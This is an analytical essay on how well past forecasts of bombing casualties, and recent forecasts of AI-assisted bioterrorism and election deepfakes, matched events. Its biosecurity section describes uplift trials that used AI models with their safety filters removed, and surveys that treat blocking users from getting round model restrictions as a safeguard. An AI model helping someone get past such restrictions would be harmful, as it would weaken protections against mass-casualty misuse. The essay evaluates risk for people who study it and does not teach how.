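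The forecast contributed more directly to the creation of the emergency hospital service. By October 1939 the government had installed nearly 1,000 new operating theatres and was setting up blood transfusion and laboratory services. The first patients were mostly soldiers. The service admitted about 82,000 sick servicemen in the first eight months of the war, and then some 32,000 more from the army evacuated from France and Belgium. Nearly 46,000 air-raid casualties followed between September 1940 and May 1941.

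Titmuss writes in *Preparations* that the hospital system at the end of the war owed at least as much to the war that people had expected as to the one that happened. The government surveyed the country's hospitals properly for the first time and made charities and local authorities work together. Two years into the war, ministers promised a comprehensive hospital service when the war ended, and the National Health Service opened in 1948.

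### Whether a lower forecast would have been enough

If the Air Staff had used a rate of 15 to 20 casualties per ton and kept its tonnage estimates, it would have forecast 10,500 to 14,000 casualties a day from 700 tons of bombs. That is still two to three times the 5,000 it forecast in 1924 for the first day of a war. The 1924 forecast had been enough for a committee to start planning the evacuation of London in 1931, so shelters and evacuation would probably have gone ahead anyway.

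The hospital plans would have changed more. The Ministry of Health assumed 72 casualties per ton and expected to need 430,000 beds by the fourth week of a war. At 15 to 20 casualties per ton, the same calculation gives about 90,000 to 120,000 beds, or more if Germany attacked several cities at once. In March 1939 England and Wales had about 80,000 beds suitable for treating casualties over a long period, so the ministry would still have needed a national scheme.

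A Cabinet committee chose the target of 300,000 beds in April 1939 as the most the country could manage, rather than deriving it from the forecast. The ministry would have aimed for 300,000 whether it expected to need 430,000 beds or 2.8 million. If the forecast had been about 100,000, the country could have provided that many, and officials could have asked which patients it was safe to move.

The higher forecast may have been needed to overcome political resistance. Local authorities, voluntary hospitals and the Treasury all had reasons to resist a single national service, and Titmuss thinks they gave way only when the casualty estimates became alarming and war seemed close. In 1926 the Ministry of Health had estimated that London would need 36,000 beds at the start of a war, but nine years later the government was only beginning to ask local authorities to plan for casualties. Even in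 1939 the Treasury approved only half of the 80,000 beds in temporary huts that the ministry wanted. But war was a distant prospect in 1926, so the slow response to that estimate doesn't show that a forecast of 100,000 beds would have failed to prompt action in 1938. And the people harmed by the exaggeration were mostly sick civilians, who had no say in it.

Much of the harm to discharged patients came from the expectation that heavy bombing would begin within hours. In July 1939 the ministry told hospitals that, at the first warning of war, they should start daily lists of patients who could go home within 24 hours. The lists took little effort to keep, and hospitals could have kept most of those patients until the first heavy raids. Waiting would have been risky if a knock-out blow had come on the first night, but even in the official forecast, the number of casualties in hospital built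 up over four weeks. When the government prepared for bombing and invasion in the summer of 1940, it ruled out another mass discharge and looked for extra beds in private houses, schools and hotels.

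## 1942–1945: casualties per ton in Germany and Japan

By 1942 British officials had records of the Blitz, which they used to forecast what their own bombers would do to Germany. Before the Blitz, they had to reason from a few raids on London in 1917 and 1918.

### Lord Cherwell's calculation

On 30 March 1942 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, sent Churchill a minute estimating how many Germans British bombers could make homeless. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, the official history of the campaign, prints it in full (Webster and Frankland, 1961). Cherwell wrote that, according to studies of Birmingham, Hull and other towns, a ton of bombs on a built-up area demolished 20 to 40 homes and made 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected each new bomber to fly about fourteen missions, carrying three tons of bombs each time, or roughly 40 tons in its lifetime.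 Britain planned to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, and he assumed that half their bombs would hit built-up areas.

10,000 bombers × 40 tons × ½ × 100 to 200 people = 20 to 40 million people

About 22 million Germans lived in the 58 towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Cherwell concluded that most of them would lose their homes and that this would break the spirit of the German people.

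The top of his range is nearly twice the population of the towns, because he used a fixed rate per ton, as the pre-war casualty forecasts had. If bombs fell at random across the 58 towns, many would hit homes whose occupants had already left, and the same tonnage would make about 13 to 18 million people homeless.

Cherwell also seems to have counted badly damaged houses as demolished. The Ministry of Home Security's *Note on the sociological effect of the air raids on Birmingham* (1942) gives 2,000 deaths and 18,000 seriously damaged houses, or nine houses for each death. At Titmuss's rate of 4.2 deaths per ton for Birmingham, that is 38 seriously damaged houses per ton, near the top of Cherwell's range. In London, a ton of high explosive destroyed ten houses and made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable. Cherwell's estimate of 100 to 200 people made homeless per ton was therefore reasonable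 as a count of everyone who had to leave home, but many of them could go back.

Cherwell's claim about morale had less support. He wrote that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than losing friends or relatives, and that Hull had shown signs of strain after losing a tenth of its houses. But the ministry's note described the raids' effect on work and morale as low. Cherwell wrote his minute after Zuckerman and Bernal had drafted their survey of Hull and Birmingham, *A quantitative study of the total effects of air-raids* (1942), but before the ministry produced its final report on 8 April. Bernal, who had also forecast the damage to Coventry, recalled in a letter to *The Times* (1961) that Cherwell accepted that bombing had done little to Birmingham's morale or production, and concluded that German cities needed much heavier bombing. Cherwell might have been right, but he could not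 tell from a survey that found little effect how much more bombing would produce a large one.

### Tizard, Blackett and the post-war verdict

Sir Henry Tizard, another senior government scientist, disputed Cherwell's estimate of the tonnage. He expected the factories to deliver about 7,000 bombers to Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force, instead of 10,000. He pointed out that if each flew an average of fourteen missions, Britain would have lost them all by the end of the period and its force would be no larger than at the start. These two corrections halved the total weight of bombs. He also thought that crews flying at night against strong defences would drop only a quarter of their bombs on the towns, so 50,000 tons would hit them instead of Cherwell's 200,000. He thought this would do great damage but would not decide the war.

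Cherwell replied that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly to spare the Prime Minister some arithmetic, and that even Tizard's tonnage would be catastrophic for Germany. Tizard did not object in principle to bombing towns. As The Spectator (1965) observed, he was weighing the results of bombing against the resources it required, and he thought the bombers would achieve more against German submarines. Patrick Blackett, the navy's director of operational research, agreed.

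Neither side had much evidence on whether destroying homes would lead to defeat. The government asked a judge, Mr Justice Singleton, to assess what bombing would achieve over the next eighteen months. He could not establish how far the Blitz had reduced British production or harmed morale, so he had no baseline for judging a forecast about Germany. Webster and Frankland remark that Cherwell's figures seemed probable only to people who already believed in the policy. The Air Staff had chosen to attack whole towns before Cherwell wrote his minute, but the minute helped to protect the bomber force when the navy and army wanted its aircraft.

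A passage quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard* gives what became the usual verdict, that Tizard thought Cherwell's estimate was five times too high, Blackett thought it was six times too high, and the post-war bombing survey showed it was ten times too high. Tizard's figures in the official history imply a factor of four, not five. It is also doubtful that the tenfold figure came from the survey. The zoologist Solly Zuckerman traced it to a lecture by Blackett, one of Cherwell's opponents, and wrote to Lord Birkenhead in 1961 that the American survey's report on housing contained nothing about Cherwell's overestimate.

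The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (reprinted 1987) estimated that bombing made 7.5 million Germans homeless. The Allies dropped about 1.36 million tons on Germany, so each ton made between five and six people homeless on average. Cherwell had expected 400,000 tons to make most of 22 million people homeless, or up to 55 per ton, about ten times as many. This comparison is somewhat unfair to him, because the Allies aimed many of their bombs at oil plants, railways and other targets outside the towns, and hit the same towns repeatedly.

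Like Cherwell, the RAF's director of bomber operations expected decisive results from a fairly small tonnage. Three days after Cherwell's minute, he compared it with a colleague's estimate, found only slight differences, and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough to do decisive damage (Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley*). The Allies eventually dropped more than five times that weight on Germany, which surrendered only after their armies had occupied much of the country.

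### The Air Staff's forecast of German deaths

In November 1942 Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, made a fuller forecast for his fellow chiefs of staff. He assumed that British and American bombers would drop 1.25 million tons of bombs on Germany in 1943 and 1944, and that each ton would do as much harm as a ton of German bombs had done to Britain in 1940 and 1941. The table compares his forecast with the American survey's estimates for the whole war.

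| | Portal's forecast | Outcome | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons | 1,250,000 | 1,360,000 | 0.9 |
| Civilians killed | 900,000 | 300,000 | 3 |
| People made homeless | 25 million | 7.5 million | 3.3 |
| Homes | 6 million destroyed | 3.6 million destroyed or badly damaged | 1.7 |
| Deaths per ton | 0.72 | 0.22 | 3.3 |

This forecast was much better than the 1937 one, which predicted twelve times too many casualties per ton. Portal's 0.72 deaths per ton is far below the 3.7 that Titmuss found in London and close to the rate for Britain as a whole, about 0.85. A national rate was the right kind to use, because many British bombs would miss German towns, just as many German bombs had missed British ones.

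His forecast of tonnage was nearly right, but his forecast of deaths was three times too high. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked as a statistician at Bomber Command, wrote in his memoir *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006) that German civilians had good shelters and warnings and used them. Many bombs also fell far from people. The American survey found that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precise targets landed within 1,000 feet of them.

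Portal then argued that German industry, strained by the war in Russia, would be less able than Britain's to withstand such an attack. The American investigators found the opposite. German factories had spare machinery, many worked only one shift a day, and raids on cities did little to slow war production before the autumn of 1944. Morale suffered and many Germans lost faith in victory, but most kept going to work. Portal had misjudged what the deaths would achieve as well as their number, which he got wrong by a factor of three.

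Sir Dudley Pound, the head of the navy, had asked for a scientific committee to check the estimate, and suggested Cherwell, Tizard, Blackett and Bernal among its members. Portal refused, saying that they would disagree and cause delay, and that the chiefs of staff should ask Cherwell if they wanted advice. As before the war, the service that wanted more bombers was also forecasting what they could do. It also could not quickly compare the forecast with events. In December 1943, more than four months after bombing destroyed much of Hamburg, an Air Ministry minister told Parliament that he could give no reliable estimate of how many Germans British bombers had killed or made homeless (Hansard (1943)).

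### Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo

A national average does not show the raids that came closest to prewar fears. On the night of 27 July 1943, British bombers started a firestorm in Hamburg, in which many fires joined into one and drew in violent winds. Dyson puts the deaths at about 40,000. *Death from the skies* (Sheffield, 2013), a review of Richard Overy's history of the bombing war, gives 18,500 for that night and 37,000 for the whole series of raids. German estimates that reached the American survey in 1945 ranged from 60,000 to 100,000.

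Dyson counts 791 bombers in the first raid of the series. If a similar number came on the night of the firestorm, each carrying three tons, they dropped about 2,400 tons. The table uses the same assumed weight for Dresden, where British bombers started another firestorm in February 1945 and between 25,000 and 60,000 people died. For Japan, it uses the figures in the American survey's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, with Dyson's estimate of 100,000 deaths as the upper figure for Tokyo.

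| | Tons | Killed | Deaths per ton | Casualties per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, whole war | 1,360,000 | 300,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Hamburg, 27–28 July 1943 | about 2,400 (estimate) | 18,500–40,000 | 8–17 | |
| Dresden, February 1945 | about 2,400 (assumption) | 25,000–60,000 | 10–25 | |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | 1,667 | 83,600–100,000 | 50–60 | 111–121 |
| Average of 93 raids on Japanese cities | 1,129 | 1,850 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

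The bomb weights for Hamburg and Dresden are in British long tons. The American figures are probably in short tons. If so, Tokyo's rate in long tons would be 12 percent higher, or about 125 casualties per ton even using the lower death toll.

In Tokyo, a ton of bombs caused more than twice as many casualties as the planning rate of 50, and about three times as many deaths as that rate implied. The casualty rate was also close to the 121 per ton of the two daylight raids in 1917. Yet the average raid on a Japanese city caused only 3.3 casualties per ton, so no single rate could describe what bombing did to a city. The Tokyo raid accounted for less than 2 percent of the bombs dropped on Japanese cities, but for between a third and just over half of all casualties from conventional bombing, depending on which of the survey's totals one uses.

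### Why fire made such a difference

An explosive bomb mostly harms the people near it. The harm from an incendiary bomb depends on whether its fire spreads, which has more to do with the city and the weather than with the bomb's weight. The British knew this when they picked Lübeck as a target in March 1942. The official Canadian history says Bomber Command chose the port partly for its narrow streets and old timbered houses. Almost half the weight of bombs dropped there was incendiary.

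Dyson thought a firestorm needed many old buildings close together, a dense concentration of incendiaries among them, and an unstable atmosphere, all at once. He writes that Bomber Command tried to start one every time it attacked a city but succeeded only in Hamburg and Dresden, and never learned why it failed so often. A typical large raid killed a few thousand people, and a firestorm killed more than ten times as many, partly because people suffocated or burned in the shelters.

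Tokyo burned even more readily than the German cities, as Haldane had expected of Japan, and the Americans built their campaign around fire. In March 1945 they stopped dropping high explosive on the largest cities and sent their B-29 bombers in at night with incendiaries, at about 7,000 feet, lower than usual. They could do this because Japan had few night fighters and weak anti-aircraft guns. Flying lower let each aircraft carry more, about six tons over Tokyo. In the first ten days the Americans lost 22 aircraft in 1,595 flights, or 1.4 percent, while Bomber Command usually lost about 5 percent over Germany.

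The part of Tokyo that the bombers attacked held about 200 people per acre (130,000 per square mile). Titmuss's most crowded group of London districts had 40 or more people per acre and suffered about 20 casualties per ton. If casualties rose in proportion to density, Tokyo's greater density alone could bring that rate somewhere near Tokyo's. People in Tokyo also had little protection. Japan was short of steel and concrete by the time it took shelters seriously, so each family had to dig its own, typically a hole with a roof of bamboo and a little earth.

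Many Japanese cities were dense, with wooden houses and poor shelters, but most raids on them killed far fewer people than the Tokyo raid. Two days later, the Americans attacked Nagoya on a similar scale and burned two square miles, compared with almost sixteen in Tokyo. A later raid destroyed 47 percent of Yokohama, a city of 900,000, in less than an hour and killed fewer than 5,000 people. The dead were about 1 percent of the people whose districts burned, compared with about 4 percent in Tokyo.

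Some of this difference was probably due to chance, especially the wind, and some to learning. The Tokyo raid took people by surprise, but afterwards they knew what a fire raid was. The survey found that evacuation had reduced casualties, and that the firebreaks in Japanese cities, which seldom stopped the flames, gave people a way out. In London in 1917, too, the first daylight raid was the deadliest.

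### Whether the pre-war fears were wrong or early

The Air Staff's forecast of January 1937 implied 175,000 casualties from 3,500 tons of bombs on the worst day. Tokyo suffered about 185,000 casualties in one night from less than half that tonnage. The pre-war planners were right that bombers could cause casualties on this scale, but they expected them in the wrong city and several years before anyone had the aircraft, the incendiary tactics and the opportunity.

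The forecasters were wrong to think that an air force could cause such heavy casualties every day. The 1937 forecast was for 1.8 million casualties in sixty days. Germany had about 1.1 million in the whole war, and Japan about 806,000 in nine months, including those from the atomic bombs. After Hamburg, Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, warned Hitler that more attacks like it might quickly end the war, but the RAF could not produce them. On its fourth raid on Hamburg, six days after the firestorm, it met heavy cloud and scattered its bombs over the countryside. Sheffield argues that destroying cities at short, regular intervals was beyond any air force before nuclear weapons.

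This distinction would have helped the planners of 1937. A hospital service needs millions of beds if it expects a raid like Tokyo's every day, but if it might face one such raid, it needs reserves it can move quickly to the stricken city.

### Hiroshima

On 6 August 1945 a single American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The American survey estimated that it killed 70,000 to 80,000 people and injured about as many. Dividing these casualties by the bomb's weight would be useless for forecasting, because the explosion was nuclear and a heavier bomb of the same kind would not necessarily have released more energy.

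Investigators measured the harm by distance instead. The British Mission to Japan used records of schoolchildren doing war work across the city. It estimated that the bomb killed 95 percent of people within a quarter of a mile of the centre of the damage, 35 percent of those between three quarters of a mile and a mile away, and half a percent of those between one and a half and two miles away. An official could combine such figures with a map of where people lived to forecast deaths in another city, much as Bernal and Garwood had forecast deaths from ordinary bombs in Coventry.

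The American survey estimated that causing damage and casualties similar to Hiroshima's would have taken 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs, including 500 tons designed to kill people with fragments. That is about 70 casualties per ton, more than twenty times the average in the survey's table of raids on Japanese cities. Only a raid more like the one on Tokyo would have matched that rate.

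## 2025–2026: forecasts of deaths from AI-assisted biological attack

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, with or without the help of AI. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, five of them through anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001, according to a review cited in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). Forecasters of deaths from an AI-assisted epidemic therefore have no comparable event to work from, whereas the Air Staff could draw on eighteen raids on London.

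AI companies regularly test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Test scores do not measure how many people might die, so Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, built a model to estimate the number. It covers only attacks in which one to five people, acting without the backing of a state or organisation, release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. Because it leaves out states, larger groups and laboratory accidents, Righetti regards his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

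### Righetti's model, factor by factor

Like the air-raid forecast, the model is a multiplication:

people able × share not stopped × share willing × chance of spread × deaths = expected deaths per year

Righetti made separate estimates for biologists with laboratory doctorates, for graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and for everyone else. The table gives his central values today and, after each arrow, the values he expects if AI models reach two thresholds. The first is a controlled trial finding that AI raises from 1 to 11 percent the share of science graduates able to make a known virus in three months. The second is AI helping graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The last row is calculated from the others.

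| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Not stopped by practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Willing to try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack per year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

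The first row has the best evidence. Righetti started from American statistics on degrees, scaled them up to the world and left out people who could not afford the equipment.

The share able to make a virus is much less certain. When he wrote, Righetti knew of no public experiment on how well beginners do this kind of laboratory work. Some experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought most beginners could succeed. He also had to guess how long an attacker would keep trying. He assumed, based mainly on past terrorist plots and a survey, that about half of those still trying give up each time the effort doubles. He checked this against how long people keep up diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.

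Some people who could succeed in a well-equipped laboratory would fail to get the materials or would attract the attention of the police. To estimate how many would get through, Righetti looked at terrorist plots, attempts to assassinate American presidents (2 of 32 injured the target) and large robberies (18 of 23 succeeded). His summary tables label his estimates as the share "caught or stopped", but they are the share who get through. He also writes that he settled on 50 percent for people without a biology doctorate, but his calculation uses 26 percent. Using 50 percent would hardly change the estimate of today's risk, but it would almost double the estimate of the risk with AI, from about 1 percent a year to about 2 percent.

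The evidence is weakest on how many people would want to carry out such an attack. Righetti found about two scientifically trained people in thirty years who might have used a contagious agent if they could, which gave a rate of 0.01 per million a year. A comparison with would-be presidential assassins gave 0.1, and he chose 0.03 for science graduates. Survey answers for the same group ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million, and he gave them little weight. Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some experts told him the true number was over ten a year.

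Righetti put the chance that a released virus would spread widely at 20 percent. This is roughly the product of three judgements (40, 50 and 80 percent), which he based largely on private conversations with experts. He had good reason to withhold the details, but without them outsiders cannot check the figure. He estimated the number of deaths from the record of natural epidemics, which gave a range of 100,000 to 10 million and a mean of 2.5 million.

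Multiplying these values gives a 0.15 percent chance of such an epidemic each year, or about one in 650. If AI models reach both thresholds, the chance rises to about 1 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 0.15 to 13 percent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with an interval from 1,200 to 305,000. These death tolls are averages over many possible years, including a few in which millions might die and many more, almost all of the total, in which nobody would.

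In the model, AI increases the number of people able to carry out an attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the additional people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk today, but with AI about 60 percent of it comes from science graduates.

Much of the increase comes from assumptions beyond the trial result that defines the first threshold. If only the graduates' laboratory success changed, from 1 to 11 percent, the annual risk would be about 0.5 percent. Righetti's estimate reaches 1 percent because he also assumed that AI would double biologists' success, multiply everyone else's by twenty and make people without biology doctorates twice as willing to try. These effects are plausible, but a company that ran the trial and found the 10-point rise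 would have measured less than half of the final risk.

### Why the death totals do not multiply out

A reader who multiplies Righetti's probability by his number of deaths will not get his total:

1.05 percent × 2.5 million deaths = about 26,000 deaths a year

The reported figure is 14,000. The probabilities are consistent with the table, so the difference comes from the number of deaths. The 2.5 million is the mean of a very lopsided range. Righetti used a lognormal curve for this factor, on which half of all such epidemics would kill fewer than about 1 million people, but a small number of enormous ones raise the mean to between 2 and 3 million. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, drawing a new value for each factor every time, and reported the median total. The median does not depend on how large the largest totals are, so it is well below a product that includes a mean.

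"Expected deaths" usually means the average, and the average of these simulations must be much higher than 14,000. A lognormal curve fitted to Righetti's interval has an average of roughly 60,000 to 80,000 deaths a year. Someone deciding how much to spend on safeguards would normally want the average. Righetti valued the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, and using the average would make that sum several times larger. But the average depends mostly on simulations at the top of the range, where the willingness to attack, the chance of spread and the death toll are all high, and nobody has much evidence about any of these.

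### What the reviewers thought

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) read a draft of Righetti's report and made their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower than his.

| | Annual risk today | Annual risk with AI | Expected deaths today | Expected deaths with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 2,000 | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
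| Reviewers' median | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because they had seen Righetti's numbers and reasoning before giving their own. He acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Individual reviewers also disagreed so much that some of their 90 percent intervals for the same factor did not overlap. One wrote that errors would probably compound from step to step, and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

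### A test passed at least five years early

A larger survey asked people for forecasts without showing them Righetti's. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI models met certain tests, such as matching a top team of virologists on written questions about experiments that had gone wrong. (Righetti was an author of the survey and used its answers in his model, so the two forecasts are not independent.)

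Most experts in the survey expected models to pass these tests between 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute then ran the virology test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. Models had probably also passed a second test, which required long written answers.

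Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk for 2028 was already five times their baseline, but the experts may not have intended this. A forecaster who expects models to pass a test in the 2030s, and is asked to suppose that they pass it by early 2026, may imagine a world in which AI has advanced much faster in every respect. The same forecaster might reasonably give a lower figure if models passed the test but remained unremarkable in other ways.

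Respondents expected safeguards to reduce the risk greatly. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, the median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies stopped users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Both figures are judgements about a hypothetical situation, and the survey did not test the safeguards.

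### The Active Site trial

The link between test scores and what people can do in a laboratory was easier to check. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. About half, chosen at random, had access to the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the others had the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together imitate the making of a virus, using a harmless one.

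Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models included o3, which had matched the virologists a few months earlier, and Active Site used versions without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. So a model could answer experts' questions as well as experts did and still not help more beginners complete the tasks. Some participants could not get correct answers from the models or could not tell when an answer was wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

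Nine successes are too few to rule out a benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with such low success rates would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. There were also signs that AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of those without AI. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

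The result does count against a very large effect. The difference in success on the core tasks was probably between 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group and 7 in favour of AI. Righetti's first threshold requires a gain of 10 points, so the models of mid-2025 had probably not reached it, at least with users like these. But participants in his trial would have to make a virus from start to finish and buy many of their own materials, whereas Active Site supplied everything and split the work into separate tasks. That may be why 6.6 percent succeeded without AI, compared with the 1 percent that Righetti assumed for science graduates.

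### Who forecast the trial best

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions. "Uplift" is the usual term for how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other tools, such as the internet.

| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI |
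|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, but the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. The virologists mainly misjudged how easily beginners could do the work. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, close to the 1.4-fold benefit that Hong and colleagues estimated across all tasks. The superforecasters expected the success rate to double.

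The forecasters had made two opposite mistakes, counting the one in the earlier survey. They expected models to pass a written test at least five years later than they did, and to help beginners in a laboratory much more than they did. Someone who corrected for the first mistake by assuming that everything in AI arrives early would have made the second one worse.

The trial hardly changed forecasters' estimates of the danger. Before it, the median forecast was a 0.3 percent chance in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent.

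That change is small for people who had predicted five times as much success with AI as occurred, but it may be the right size. The forecast covered accidents and attacks by skilled biologists, and a trial of beginners provides little evidence about either. In Righetti's model, too, most of today's risk comes from people with doctorates. The low initial median of 0.3 percent is harder to explain, because models had by then passed the virology test that experts in the first survey associated with 1.5 percent. The people surveyed were different, and some may have assumed that safeguards would work. Forecasters may also take a test less seriously once a model has passed it and no disaster has followed.

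The forecasters also disagreed widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from evidence.

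### What the trial cannot show about newer models

Most of the models in the trial had been released by June 2025, and participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the later weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced AI could do. They expect people to get better at using models, and they point to newer tools that make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences. Such mistakes were one of the main things that held participants back. The trial therefore cannot show that the models of late 2026 would be as little help.

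Newer evidence comes mostly from written tasks. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos Preview helped biologists with doctorates write protocols. They did better with the model than with the internet alone, though none of their plans was fully workable. Such biologists are the group that matters most in Righetti's estimate of today's risk, but the test did not measure whether they could do the laboratory work.

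Parry and colleagues also asked for predictions of future trials. If Active Site repeated its experiment with 2026 models, the median forecaster expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed, rising to 11 percent in 2030. Half the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6 and 7.5 percent, a very narrow range. In a trial of the same size, one more success would raise the result by 1.3 points, so chance could easily put it outside that range even if the forecasters had judged the models correctly. If a repeat found 25 percent success with AI and 5 percent without, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 percent.

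### What quiet years can tell

An attack could be a very long time coming, and forecasters learn little about the annual risk from years without one. If the chance of an attack is *p* each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. So after *n* years without an attack, a forecaster can be about 95 percent confident only that the annual risk is below 3 ÷ *n*. After 20 such years, a forecaster could rule out annual risks above roughly 15 percent with that confidence. Ruling out 1.5 percent would take 200 years, and 0.3 percent would take 1,000.

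Telling the two forecasts apart is just as slow. The chance of five years without an epidemic is 98.5 percent if the annual risk is 0.3 percent, and 92.7 percent if it is 1.5 percent. Someone who first thought the two forecasts equally likely should favour the lower one by about 52 to 48 after five such years, and 56 to 44 after twenty. An epidemic would be stronger evidence, because it would be five times as likely under the higher forecast, but it would come too late for the forecast to help prevent it.

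The calculation also assumes a constant risk. In these forecasts, the risk rises as models improve, so the quiet years before 2025 are even weaker evidence about later years.

In 2005, the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed experts on weapons of mass destruction, who estimated a much higher risk. Righetti reports that they put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in the next five years at 50 percent. That is about 13 percent a year. If that annual risk were right and stayed the same, the chance of twenty years without an attack would be only 6 percent, so people can test a forecast like this within a working lifetime.

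Whether the forecast event happened depends on what counts as an attack. Insurgents in Iraq set off several chlorine bombs in 2007, so on the broadest reading it did. If the experts meant mass deaths from a biological or nuclear weapon, it did not. The Brier score, a standard way of scoring forecasts, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). This forecast was 50 percent, so it gets a middling score of 0.25 on either reading.

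Failed attempts could provide evidence sooner. If people who lack the skill to succeed try as often as those who have it, Righetti's figures imply that two or three people worldwide make a serious attempt each year, and about five once AI reaches his thresholds. At the lower rate, the chance of a year with no attempts is only about 7 percent, so a complete count could show within a few years whether his estimate of people's willingness to try was badly wrong. Nobody has a complete count. Police and intelligence agencies may know of attempts they have not made public, and they may never learn of someone who gives up after a month.

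## 2024–2026: forecasts of AI harm to elections and computer networks, and the first incidents

People can already begin to check forecasts of how AI would affect elections and computer break-ins, because elections are frequent and break-ins happen every day. A forecast of an epidemic, by contrast, may go untested for decades because epidemics are so rare.

### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

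In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces". It said that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". Many people who worried about that year's elections were thinking of deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, recordings or videos made with AI. The Forum's warning implied effects large enough to notice, but nobody can score it as strictly as the air-raid forecast, because the Forum ranked risks and didn't estimate how many votes AI would change.

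Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, contrast this warning with their earlier prediction that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse". Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they examined 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world, collected by WIRED magazine. Half were not deceptive. For the other half, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI and found that it was low.

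Their sample included only the uses that WIRED knew about, and people are less likely to notice a convincing fake. The cost comparison also shows only that people could have made the same fakes without AI, not that they would have.

The best-known fake of 2024 was a recording imitating President Biden's voice, which a political consultant used in phone calls to voters that January. The New Orleans magician who made it said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. According to PolitiFact, the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. A forecaster extrapolating from that first use would have expected many more such calls, since they were so cheap to make. The consultant faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which may have discouraged imitators.

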